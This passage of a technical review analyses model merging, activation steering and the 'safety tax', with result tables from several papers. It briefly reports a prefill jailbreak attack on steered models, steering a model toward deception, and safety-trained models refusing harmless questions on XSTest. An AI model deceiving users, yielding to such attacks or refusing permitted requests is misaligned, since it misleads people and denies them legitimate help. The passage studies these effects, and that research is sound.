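The tests covered 22 merges of two to eight models from four model families. The score exceeded the threshold for five of the seven destructive merges and none of the 15 harmless ones. The last column below shows the result of the paper's repair method, PRISM.

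| Destructive merge (all Qwen2.5) | Score (× 10⁻³) | Base model | Plain average | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese + biomedical, 1.5B | 5.19 | 56.1 | 35.8 | 55.9 |
| Math + code, 1.5B | 4.94 | 56.3 | 37.1 | 55.8 |
| Math + code, 7B | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 | 67.8 |
| R1-Distill + code, 7B | 4.24 | 68.1 | 49.7 | 67.7 |
| Math-PRM + code, 7B | 4.17 | 68.1 | 53.7 | 67.6 |
| Math + finance, 7B | 0.65 | 68.1 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
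| Code + code-instruct, 7B | 0.19 | 68.1 | 39.3 | 39.3 |

Lee and colleagues chose the threshold after measuring nine of these merges, then fixed it and predicted the outcomes of fourteen more. One of the fourteen, from an earlier stage of the Japanese and biomedical pair, is not among the 22. Twelve predictions were correct, but nine of the fourteen merges were harmless, so always predicting "harmless" would have been right nine times. The score improved on that baseline by correctly predicting three of the five collapses.

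Two of those three nearly repeated the original math and code merge, which had helped set the threshold. Lee and colleagues used the same code specialist in both. In one, they merged it with R1-Distill, the reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from Qwen's math model. In the other, they merged it with Math-PRM, a model from the same Qwen math family that grades steps in math solutions. Both scores were almost identical to that of the original merge.

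The Japanese and biomedical pair is better evidence because Lee and colleagues built it to test the score. They trained one copy of the 1.5B model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts, and computed the pair's score during training. It grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. A task vector's length grows this way if successive changes are nearly perpendicular, as with the accumulated edits in the previous section. After each copy had trained on a billion tokens, the pair's score was 0.70 × 10⁻³, and the merged model scored 55.4, compared with 56.1 for the base model. At that learning rate, the fitted curve would cross the threshold at about 7.5 billion tokens.

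They then raised the learning rate fivefold and trained each model on about another billion tokens. Both specialists kept improving in their own domains, with perplexity falling from 16.7 to 12.2 on Japanese text and from 7.2 to 7.0 on biomedical text, but the merged model lost 20.3 points.

### Conflict or size?

The two missed collapses suggest that conflict isn't the main cause. Calculated from the published figures, interference made up less than 2% of the total power in both. The two specialists had changed the weights in almost the same way, so half of their average was close to half of a single large edit. A code specialist and its instruct version barely conflict, yet merging them lowered the average score from 68.1 to 39.3.

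Moving a base model partway toward a specialist can break it, even though the specialist itself works. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues left attention unchanged, so the merged model combines the base's attention layers with feed-forward layers that are partway to the specialist's. They don't test this explanation on the code and code-instruct pair.

They compare their score with other statistics using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen destructive merge scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

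| Statistic | AUC |
|---|---|
| Interference | 0.98 |
| Total power | 1.00 |
| Signal power | 1.00 |
| Share of interference from opposite signs | 0.25 |
| Average disagreement between task vectors, regardless of size | 0.08 |

Total power and signal power correctly separate the merges that collapsed from those that didn't in all 22 cases, including the two that interference misclassifies. Signal power measures the size of the change a merge makes to the weights, so the simplest explanation is that merges collapse when they move the weights too far. The two statistics that ignore size do worse than chance. A merge of eight specialists trained with the same recipe had the highest share of sign conflict, 72%, but stayed within 0.1 points of the base model.

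Lee and colleagues didn't fix a threshold on total power in advance, so total power hasn't passed the kind of test that interference has. The smallest destructive value of total power is also 21 times the largest harmless one, so it is unclear where between them collapse begins.

The rule that shortens every task vector to the length of the shortest probably helps create this gap. When Lee and colleagues added Qwen's instruct model to the destructive math and code merge, the score fell from 4.25 × 10⁻³ to 0.042 × 10⁻³ and the merge became harmless. Changing c and K accounts for less than a factor of two. Most of the rest presumably comes from shortening the math and code task vectors to the length of the much shorter instruct vector, so adding the third model mainly weakened the first two edits rather than resolving a conflict between them.

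Experiments with public models also suggest that the size of the weight change matters. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six merging methods on four Llama and Qwen base models, each with twelve public fine-tuned versions. It merged random subsets of these versions and evaluated the results on 16 benchmarks. Merging all twelve by plain task arithmetic raised the average score by 1.02 points over the base model. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which reshape the task vectors, lowered it by 2.36 and 5.36 points. These two methods moved the weights 100 to more than 300 units from the base, while the others generally stayed within 50.

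TIES gained only 0.13 points in the same experiment, but Hitit and colleagues had used preliminary tests to choose a λ of 0.1 for TIES and 1.0 for task arithmetic, so TIES stayed near the base partly because they applied it weakly. Their formula for task arithmetic adds up the task vectors at full strength, but their discussion describes averaging them, which fits the short distances better. If they did average them, each of the twelve models contributed only a twelfth of its task vector.

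Cao and colleagues instead attribute failed merges to the distance between the specialists' hidden states, the activations they compute from the same text. They merged all 28 pairs of eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists and compared the losses with this distance and with four measures of conflict between weights, including sign conflict and cosine similarity. The losses correlated significantly with the distance between hidden states for every merging method except DARE, but with none of the four weight measures.

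This is consistent with the explanation by size. All four of their weight measures are ratios or angles, which stay the same if both task vectors become ten times as long, so they never tested size itself. Larger weight changes would also tend to move the hidden states further apart. Under their theorem, if two models' hidden states are a distance Δ apart, a merge must be at least Δ/2 away from one of them. But the theorem assumes that every mixture of the models keeps a low training loss, which rules out the collapse it is supposed to explain.

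Some of the reported collapse may also be confusion about labels. On one two-way task, the 14B merge scored 12.7%, although guessing would score about 50%. A model that far below chance must often be choosing the opposite label, perhaps because another specialist learned the opposite labeling.

### A repair that removes most of the edit

PRISM averages the task vectors first and then shrinks the average. It applies a soft threshold t to each averaged change x:

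x → sign(x) · max(0, |x| − t), with t = √(2I · ln n)

Here, I is the average interference in a layer and n is the number of merged weights in it. For the 7B model's layers, the threshold t is about 6.2 times √I. If √I were 0.003, as in the example with changes of +0.004 and −0.002, t would be about 0.0186. An averaged change of 0.001 would become zero, and one of 0.020 would shrink to 0.0014. A hard threshold would also set the 0.001 change to zero but would leave the other at 0.020.

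A threshold this high removes almost all of the changes. On the math and code merge, it would keep only 0.01% of them, so a safety rule lowers the threshold until 0.1% of each weight matrix survives. This rule determines the result in every layer of that merge, so doubling or tripling the original threshold gives exactly the same model. Interference therefore helps determine whether PRISM is used on this merge, but it doesn't affect the repaired weights.

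PRISM also leaves the plain average unchanged if less than 10% of the interference comes from opposite signs, to protect one-sided changes. That is why it did not help with the two collapses that the score missed.

The next table compares edits of the 7B model by length, where 1 is the length of the full average of the math and code task vectors. "Uniform shrinking" multiplies every averaged change by the same small number, chosen to match the length of PRISM's edit.

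| Edit | Length | Six-test average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.0 |
| Uniform shrinking, c = 0.5 | 0.011 | 68.1 |
| PRISM, c = 0.5 | 0.011 | 67.8 |
| Uniform shrinking, c = 1 | 0.022 | 68.0 |
| PRISM, c = 1 | 0.022 | 64.8 |
| Hard threshold, c = 0.5 | 0.063 | 63.4 |
| Plain average, c = 0.3 | 0.30 | 63.4 |
| TIES, c = 0.5 | 0.40 | 61.1 |
| Plain average, c = 0.5 | 0.50 | 49.5 |
| Plain average, c = 0.7 | 0.70 | 35.1 |
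| Plain average, c = 1 | 1.00 | 28.8 |
| DARE with 90% deleted, c = 0.5 | 1.43 | 30.0 |

PRISM's edit has 2.2% of the plain average's length at the same coefficient. Uniform shrinking protects the model just as well at c = 0.5 and better at c = 1, where it scores 68.0 to PRISM's 64.8. Lee and colleagues point out that they needed PRISM to find the right length for the uniform version. That is true, but PRISM's success on this test still comes mainly from making the edit very weak, not from separating useful changes from noise.

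TIES's advantage also comes partly from its shorter edit. At c = 0.5, TIES beats the plain average by 11.6 points with an edit that is 20% shorter. Interpolating between c = 0.3 and c = 0.5 suggests that a plain average of the same length would score about 56, so TIES's advantage at equal length is roughly 5 points.

The damage seems to depend on how concentrated an edit is, as well as on its length. The hard threshold, which puts its whole edit into 0.1% of the weights, did as much damage as a plain average almost five times as long. The comparison between PRISM and uniform shrinking at c = 1 likewise suggests that a concentrated edit does more damage than an evenly spread one of equal length.

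The damage from the hard threshold fell mostly on tests that require written answers. It scored 19.2 points lower than PRISM at c = 0.5 on GSM8K and up to 28.6 lower on HumanEval, a programming test, but only 1.4 lower on average over the five multiple-choice tests. The two thresholds keep the same 0.1% of changes, but the hard one produces an edit almost six times as long, so the gap in scores reflects strength as well as method.

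In the sweep, the plain average at c = 0.3 also has a score above the threshold (2.55 × 10⁻³), but it loses only about 5 points, so it fits neither the harmless nor the destructive group. With c fixed at 1/K, all 22 merges fell clearly into one group or the other, but varying c shows that the loss grows gradually between them.

### How much of the specialists' skill survives

The purpose of the merge was to combine two skills. Staying close to the base model achieves little by itself, since leaving the base model unchanged does the same. The next table gives accuracy on two math tests (GSM8K and a 500-problem sample of MATH) and two programming tests.

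| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.8 | 38.2 | 56.7 | 63.8 |
| Math specialist | 83.8 | 53.6 | 34.1 | 56.2 |
| Code specialist | 82.4 | 41.4 | 59.8 | 68.4 |
| Plain average, c = 0.5 | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 27.4 |
| PRISM, c = 0.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 | 62.8 |

The repaired merge scores far better than the plain average but below the unedited base model on all four tests. On MATH, it gets 30.2%, which is 8 points below the base model, while the math specialist gets 53.6%.

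With a different programming test setup, PRISM scored slightly above the base model on all four measures, for example 65.9% against 62.8% on HumanEval. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the difference is five problems, which is well within chance. The uniformly shrunken merge scored slightly below the base model on all four measures. There is no good evidence here that the repaired merge is more useful than the base model, and the math specialist is the better choice for someone who needs strong math.

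Plain averaging does better than PRISM when a merge is harmless. Merging R1-Distill with Tulu-3, an assistant model, raised the benchmark average from 59.3 for the Llama base model they share to 62.6. PRISM would have reached only 59.6, losing most of this gain. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using PRISM only above the threshold. This is sensible, but a low score doesn't guarantee that a merge is safe. They report that 28 public pairs without a code specialist all scored below half the threshold, but so did the math and finance merge that lost 31 points.

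### Merges of behavioral and safety edits

Most of these experiments merged skills, so applying their results to behavioral edits is an inference, though a reasonable one because the arithmetic doesn't depend on what a task vector does. Behavioral edits may be safer to merge because they often come from short training runs that move the weights less.

Three of the merges Lee and colleagues tested involved behavioral specialists: a role-play model with the math specialist, a safety classifier with a Japanese model, and Tulu-3 with a variant trained on people's preferences between answers. All three were harmless, with scores at most a hundredth of the threshold. However, the tests measured only capability, so the role-play or safety behavior could have disappeared without affecting the results. Lee and colleagues say that merged models need a separate safety evaluation.

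He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, tested more directly whether such behavior survives merging. They trained five specialists from each of eight Llama and Gemma base models: one each for math, code, multilingual understanding, following instructions and safety. The safety tests mostly counted how often a model refused harmful requests. Half of the base models had only been pretrained. For these, the best merges reached about 80% of the specialists' performance at 2 or 3 billion parameters, and merges at 8 or 9 billion reached more than 90%. The other half had also been trained to follow instructions, and their merges consistently reached more than 90%.

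These percentages overstate how much of the training survived, because they include what the base model could already do. If the base model scores 45 and the specialist 50, a merged model that gained nothing from the specialist still gets 90%. The headline figures also average over all five areas, so they don't show how well safety survived.

He and colleagues also measured capability loss on tests outside the five areas, such as MMLU, reading comprehension and translation. Smaller coefficients preserved more of the base model's knowledge but gave worse results in the five areas. Keeping only the largest changes also helped preserve knowledge, while DARE's random deletion worked less well. A single model trained on all five areas usually beat the merged models in those areas but lost more capability on the other tests.

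The most direct evidence on behavioral edits comes from Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*. They fine-tuned an 8B Llama model on dialogues showing a high or low level of one of five personality traits, such as extraversion. With a single task vector, the model followed instructions about as well as before at every strength from 0.1 to 2.0. When they merged five vectors, one per trait, performance dropped once the strengths added up to more than 2.0, or more than 0.4 each.

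Control over the traits also got worse. With a single vector, the correlation between its strength and the model's score on a personality questionnaire was above 0.9. With five, the average correlation fell to 0.58. DARE raised it to 0.65, while TIES left it unchanged in the Llama model and lowered it from 0.55 to 0.31 in a Qwen model. Prompting for all five traits worked better than any merge, with a correlation of 0.83 in the Llama model.

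Sun and colleagues attribute the weaker control to interference, but part of the drop may come from the range of strengths they tested. They varied the strength of single vectors up to 2.0, but that of merged vectors only from 0.1 to 0.4. A narrower range usually lowers a correlation, even if each step in strength has the same effect.

It is also unclear why merging made the model worse at following instructions. All ten personality vectors had cosine similarities above 0.3 with one another, probably because they all learned the same style of dialogue. Five vectors of equal length with similarities of 0.3, each at a strength of 0.5, add up to an edit 1.66 times as long as one vector. A single vector at a strength of 2.0 is longer than that and did no measurable harm, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

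The changes that the vectors share could explain the harm. Shared changes add up fully, so five vectors at 0.5 each apply the shared part at a strength of 2.5. Sun and colleagues never tested a single vector above 2.0. If one vector at 2.5 harmed the model in the same way, the cause would be too much of the same change, and the traits wouldn't need to conflict.

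## What stronger steering vectors do to knowledge, reasoning and fluency

In an early study, *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) measured how a chat model's answers get worse as a steering vector gets stronger. They steered Llama-2-chat-7B to resist requests for harmful content by adding a vector at every token in layers 2 to 22. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions on topics such as math, coding and roleplay. The table's last column covers an attack in which the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. The table omits the minus sign that the paper puts before each strength.

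| Strength | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 6.24 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | 74% |

Raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.75 lowered the MT-Bench score by 1.38 points, almost three times as much as the two earlier increases combined. If the loss grew with the square of the strength, the total loss at 0.75 would have been about 1.1 points, but it was 1.86. The quadratic rule for small edits therefore does not hold at 0.75, even though that strength stops only about a fifth of the attacks that had worked before.

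In a footnote, Stickland and colleagues say that losing 1 point on MT-Bench is roughly equivalent to halving the compute used for pretraining. By that measure, the strongest edit reduced the model's performance by more than halving its pretraining compute would have. The comparison applies only to the size of the loss. Unlike a model that never learned some things because it was trained with half the compute, a steered model recovers everything when the strength returns to zero.

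### Twenty-three methods on the same tests

Results from one vector in one model can't show whether a better method would avoid the loss. The broadest comparison is SteerScope, a test suite that *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced in October 2026. It covers 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen edit activations, and the other four are two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning.

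The goal of each edit is to work one of 500 concepts into the model's answers. A language model rates how clearly the concept appears, on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven other scores measure side effects:

- Two come from the same judge, for fluency and for relevance to the user's instruction.
- Four are capability tests: MMLU, MATH, SuperGLUE (eight language-understanding tasks) and IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions such as a word limit.
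- Five concern safety and reliability: truthfulness, two measures of social bias, the success of attacks, and refusals of harmless requests.

The composite side effect is the average loss over all eleven:

composite = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

where each d is the loss on one score divided by that score's full range. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. Most of the activation methods ran at 14 strengths, so the comparison covers whole curves.

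On those curves, the concept score and the composite generally rose together. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12. Another language model also wrote a prompt asking for the concept, and no activation method at any strength exceeded this prompt's concept score without also having a larger composite.

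The next table shows relevance and fluency for some of the methods, on English instructions and 50 of the concepts. Each method ran at the strength that gave it the best combination of concept, relevance and fluency scores. A-PSR adds a learned vector at every layer and varies the strength from token to token. Its training uses the same written prompts. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction, and so does RePS, which Xu and colleagues also tested.

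| Method | Concept gain (2B) | Relevance loss (2B) | Fluency loss (2B) | Concept gain (9B) | Relevance loss (9B) | Fluency loss (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
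| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Some of these rows show that the relevance and fluency lost for a given effect depend heavily on the method. In the 2B model, RePS and the written prompt produced about the same amount of the concept, but RePS lost four times as much relevance and twelve times as much fluency. In the 9B model, A-PSR and RePS had almost the same effect, but A-PSR lost less than a third as much relevance.

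The plain difference of average activations, the most common way to make a steering vector, did badly in both models. According to the paper, this is because the vector is computed from activation statistics without checking how it affects the output. Training a vector includes that check.

Some users might prefer A-PSR to the written prompt because, in the 9B model, it produced 0.33 points more of the concept, though it also lost 0.16 points more relevance. A blunter prompt, which tells the model to use the concept even if it makes no sense, gained 1.45 points and lost 0.51 points of relevance, with no loss of fluency. Changing the prompt can therefore also strengthen the effect, though a coefficient gives finer control.

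At low strengths, some vectors improved scores they were not meant to affect. In the 2B model, some raised MMLU accuracy, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, as expected from a first-order effect.

### Limits of the composite score

An average of eleven scores depends on how much weight each one gets, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. The written prompt kept its position in 99.8% of them for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model. When the weights were concentrated on a few scores, those figures fell to 89% and 92%. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities may therefore find a steering method that has a stronger effect than the prompt and harms those abilities less.

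Averaging also makes a severe loss in one ability look small. If MATH accuracy fell by 60 points and nothing else changed, the composite would be only 0.055, about half of A-PSR's. Some safety scores can even improve when a model breaks, because a judge is unlikely to call gibberish a successful attack and a model that answers at random shows little consistent bias. The composite therefore probably understates the damage at high strengths.

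Some of the tests are also easy to pass. SteerScope uses only level 1 problems from MATH, on which steering caused no loss in *VERS*. MMLU is scored without any written reasoning, and fluency is judged on at most 128 tokens. These choices tend to hide damage, and probably hide more of it for the steering methods than for the prompt. Small reported losses are therefore hard to trust, but there is little reason here to doubt that prompting did better.

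The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Both are Gemma models with at most 9 billion parameters, and Gemma is hard to steer with a fixed vector because the norm of its residual stream varies so much. The single-layer methods all act at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger one. Results differed a lot even between these two models. ReFT-r1's concept gain nearly doubled from the 2B to the 9B model, while LoRA's fell by a quarter.

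LoRA and full fine-tuning were tested only at full strength, so the comparison doesn't show how a scaled-down weight edit would have done. The task is also unusual because inserting an unrelated concept into an answer makes it less relevant almost by definition, which isn't true of making a model more cautious or concise. The result is strong evidence about inserting concepts into two Gemma models, but weaker evidence about behavioral edits in general.

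A strength that works in one language can be too high in another. The researchers kept each method's strength the same and switched the language from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the 2B model, the difference-of-averages vector produced as much of the concept as before, but its relevance loss grew from 0.27 to 0.61 and its fluency loss from 0.26 to 0.58. Of the 13 methods with a clear effect in English, relevance loss grew for 11 and fluency loss for 9.

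### Does knowledge or reasoning fail first?

Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU scores barely changed at steering strengths that already made the model's writing incoherent. In another experiment, factual knowledge declined while the text stayed fluent, so stronger steering doesn't always damage fluency before knowledge.

In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) wanted models to judge arguments by their logic, whether or not the conclusion is believable. For example, the argument "All finned things live in the desert, and dolphins have fins, so dolphins live in the desert" is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but models often call it invalid because the conclusion is false.

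The edit moves the activations toward those the model would have if letters replaced the words, as in "All A are B". A small trained network predicts this target, ĥ, separately for each argument. The edited activation is a mixture:

h ← (1 − α)h + αĥ

The strength α ranges from 0 to 1. Its effect rises gradually from the start of the argument and is full only at the last token. Across six models, the edit raised a score in English from 58 to 97 out of 100, where the score combines accuracy with resistance to believable conclusions.

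The best strengths were around 0.4 to 0.6, where perplexity on ordinary web text rose by at most 5%. At 0.8 and above, it rose by more than 10%. Maraia and colleagues also found that accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU fell more in factual subjects such as geography, biology and world history than in formal logic and abstract algebra.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an activation is the sum of a part s that represents the structure of the text and a part c that represents its content, and that the target ĥ contains only s. The mixture is then

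(1 − α)(s + c) + αs = s + (1 − α)c

The edit leaves the structure intact and removes a fraction α of the content, so half the content remains at α = 0.5. A geography question is hard to answer without knowing which country it is about, while a logic question can often be answered from its structure. Real activations don't separate this neatly, but the edit was designed to weaken content, so it should cause a larger loss on factual questions.

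The gap may have another cause. Small models often score barely better than guessing in MMLU's formal logic and abstract algebra subjects, so their accuracy there has little room to fall. Comparing the share of above-chance accuracy lost in each subject would help separate the two explanations.

If the explanation by content is right, which ability declines first depends on the direction of the edit. A vector that disrupted the model's handling of structure could harm logic before facts. The loss on a single test also varies with direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, the same method lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by about 16 points when steering honesty but only 4 when steering compassion. The paper attributes the larger loss to the method pushing harmless inputs too hard, because neutral text lies on the wrong side of the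 model's boundary for honesty. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested vectors for moral preferences at eleven strengths and reports losses of only 1 to 3 points.

Few experiments compare different abilities at the same steering strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which MMLU scores fell by a couple of points at strengths of 1 and −1, while open-ended text got worse at large strengths. These results don't show which ability declines first, because the strengths were different. If a vector has no special connection to facts or logic, long reasoning will probably fail before factual recall because it needs more correct steps in a row.

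### One token or all of them

When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may stick to what it learned. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered models to follow the document instead. Their steering directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, each with its own direction. An existing method, SPARE, steers a large batch of features, while their method, KPI, steers only the 8 to 15 that seem to matter most.

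They designed both edits to act on the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. To check for side effects, they ran MMLU and GSM8K this way and then ran MMLU again with the edit at every token. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the settings chosen on one of their two datasets:

| Model | Edit | MMLU, last token | MMLU, every token | GSM8K, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
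| Llama-3-8B | None | 64.1 | 64.1 | 38.2 |
| | SPARE | 64.2 | 24.2 | 33.1 |
| | KPI | 64.2 | 63.3 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 64.4 | 64.4 | 40.9 |
| | SPARE | 64.3 | 30.1 | 37.8 |
| | KPI | 64.2 | 62.5 | 37.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 69.6 | 69.6 | 62.6 |
| | SPARE | 68.9 | 23.0 | 53.0 |
| | KPI | 69.6 | 67.1 | 61.0 |

When SPARE edited only the last token, MMLU stayed within a point of the original, but GSM8K fell by 3 to 10 points. Bhandari and Wade saw the same contrast, but they steered every new token of a math solution. SPARE edited a single token in both tests, so repeated steering can't explain the loss on GSM8K, and even one edit can make a solution start badly.

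Applying SPARE at every token lowered MMLU scores to roughly the level of guessing, and the models produced fragments of web addresses. This much harm may not be typical of steering every token, because Zhang and colleagues had tuned the strength for a single token and then applied it unchanged to all of them, which makes the edit much stronger.

KPI did far less damage, even though it was better at making models follow the document. In Gemma, it succeeded on 76% of the conflicts in this dataset, compared with 43% for SPARE. KPI's smaller side effects may be partly due to how the researchers chose its strength. As the strength increased, the effect on the target behavior rose to a single peak and then fell. In some settings, the researchers chose a strength away from the peak because side effects were worse there.

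They also tried the same settings on a harder dataset, whose documents contain fuller arguments for the false answer. SPARE was meant to make Llama-3-8B follow the document more often, but it lowered the rate from 52% to 20%, while KPI raised it to 61%. An edit strength that works on easy inputs can therefore fail to have its intended effect on harder ones.

### How the response varies by behavior

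*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors at strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviors included punctuation habits, personality traits, deception, pirate speech and impressions of Marie Curie. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the target trait, coherence and relevance.

As strength increased, the score for the intended trait typically rose, peaked and then fell. Coherence and relevance dropped steeply from the start and approached zero at the highest strengths. A minority of behaviors, mostly related to formatting, kept improving at higher strengths.

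The categories also differed in how well steering worked compared with simply asking for the behavior in the prompt:

| Category | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's general disposition but can't supply the facts it needs to impersonate Marie Curie. The model must already have those facts, since prompting brings them out. It would be more precise to say that adding one averaged direction at one layer doesn't make the model recall them. Bas and Novak steered only layer 15, so another layer might work better.

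The paper's analysis of strengths is hard to reconcile with its table. In the analysis, character types reached some of the highest peaks and personality traits peaked lower, but in the table personality traits are far ahead. The two sets of results may come from different strengths, in which case the ranking of behaviors depends on the strength. The paper also reports an average coherence of 49 for steering and about 88 for prompting. The steering average covers all trials, and if those include strengths far beyond the peak, it understates the coherence of steering at a sensible setting.

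Sprejer and colleagues found equally large differences between behaviors when they tested MMLU with written reasoning. They used Auto Steer, a commercial tool that picks features for a requested behavior and sets their values automatically, and they tested only its default strength. The unedited 8B Llama model answered 64% of the questions correctly. Steering it to be persuasive, concise or diplomatic left accuracy at about 61%. Accuracy fell to 33% when the model was steered to be emotional, 32% for humorous and 25% for "educational", which is the same as guessing. With 171 questions per behavior, these gaps between behaviors are much too large to be chance.

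One likely reason is that answers to exam questions already sound diplomatic and to the point, so the edit had little to change. They are almost never humorous or emotional, and the edit raised those scores from about 1 to between 4 and 5 on a five-point scale. The loss may therefore reflect how far the behavior moved as well as which behavior it was. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) studied 67 behaviors and found that the size of the side effects depended mainly on the target behavior.

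Sprejer and colleagues found that less fluent answers tended to be less accurate. Answers with the lowest coherence rating were correct 30% to 35% of the time, and those with the highest rating 70% to 90%. But the correlation across individual answers was only about 0.3, so many fluent answers were wrong and some poorly written ones were right. A coherence check would detect some of the lost accuracy but miss much of it.

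Adding a request for the behavior to the prompt, with the steering unchanged, reduced the loss of accuracy. In the 8B model, accuracy rose from 46% to 53% and the behavior score from 3.34 to 3.86. For the educational style, accuracy doubled to 51%. In the 70B model, accuracy rose from 73% to 79%, but the behavior score fell from 3.57 to 3.33. At least in the smaller model, combining the prompt with a weaker vector could probably produce the same behavior with less loss of accuracy, although Sprejer and colleagues didn't test lower strengths.

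## The alignment tax: capability lost in safety and preference training

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests can greatly reduce its ability to reason. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 examples of refusals. Its average accuracy on three math and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The ordinary chat model it was built from scored 40.8%, so the safety training more than reversed the gain from reasoning training.

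Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, or the safety tax when the training is for safety. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

tax = Φ(θ₀) − Φ(θ₁)

where Φ is the score on a set of capability tests, and θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights before and after alignment. A negative tax means that the model improved. A different group, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, counts any improvement as a tax of zero. That can make an average misleading. If training has no real effect, and noise moves half the scores up by 2 points and half down by 2, the average tax is 0 under the first definition and 1 under the second.

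The measured loss of capability also depends on the starting model. Huang and colleagues started from reasoning models that answered many harmful questions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues started from finished chat models that already had some safety training, so they measured only the capability lost by adding more.

### What strength means in training

A developer can control how far training moves a model from its starting point through the number of training steps, the size of each step (set by the learning rate), and a penalty for diverging from the starting model. After training, the developer can also move the model partway back by averaging its weights with the original ones.

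The penalty appears in the usual objective for preference training, in which a model learns from people's or another model's judgments of its answers. For an answer y to a prompt x, training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here r is the reward, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the answer. A large β keeps the two models close. The same β appears in DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

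In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) varied β and the learning rate while training all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B with DPO. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Learning rate | β | Arena-Hard wins | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 0.01 | 45.5% | 8.21 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.005 | 46.7% | 8.45 |
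| 0.000005 | 0.01 | 31.0% | 7.84 |
| 0.000005 | 0.005 | 9.7% | 4.56 |

Halving the penalty helped slightly at the low learning rate but did serious harm at the high one, so tuning the two settings separately is risky. The right learning rate also depends on what is being trained. With LoRA and a β of 0.01, the win rate was 11.3% at the lower rate and 41.5% at the higher one, but only 19.8% at twenty times the higher rate. As with steering vectors, an edit that is too strong weakens the behavior it is meant to produce.

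The number of examples may be the simplest setting to reduce. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same kind of refusals. Ten examples raised its rate of safe answers from 38% to 89%, and 1,000 raised it to 99.5%, so most of the gain came from the first ten. In a separate test, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600.

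However, even ten examples made the model stop answering many harmless questions that sound dangerous. It answered all such questions on the XSTest benchmark before this training, 52% after ten examples, and 50% after 1,000.

### Three reasoning models and two kinds of refusal

Huang and colleagues used two safety datasets of 1,000 examples each. They built the first, DirectRefusal, in which every example has the same short thought followed by a refusal. The second was drawn from the existing SafeChain dataset, and its examples contain long reasoning about the request. The researchers trained all the weights of three models for five passes through the data, then asked each model 1,000 harmful questions.

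| Model | Safety training | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| | DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| | SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| | DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| | SafeChain | 54.5% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
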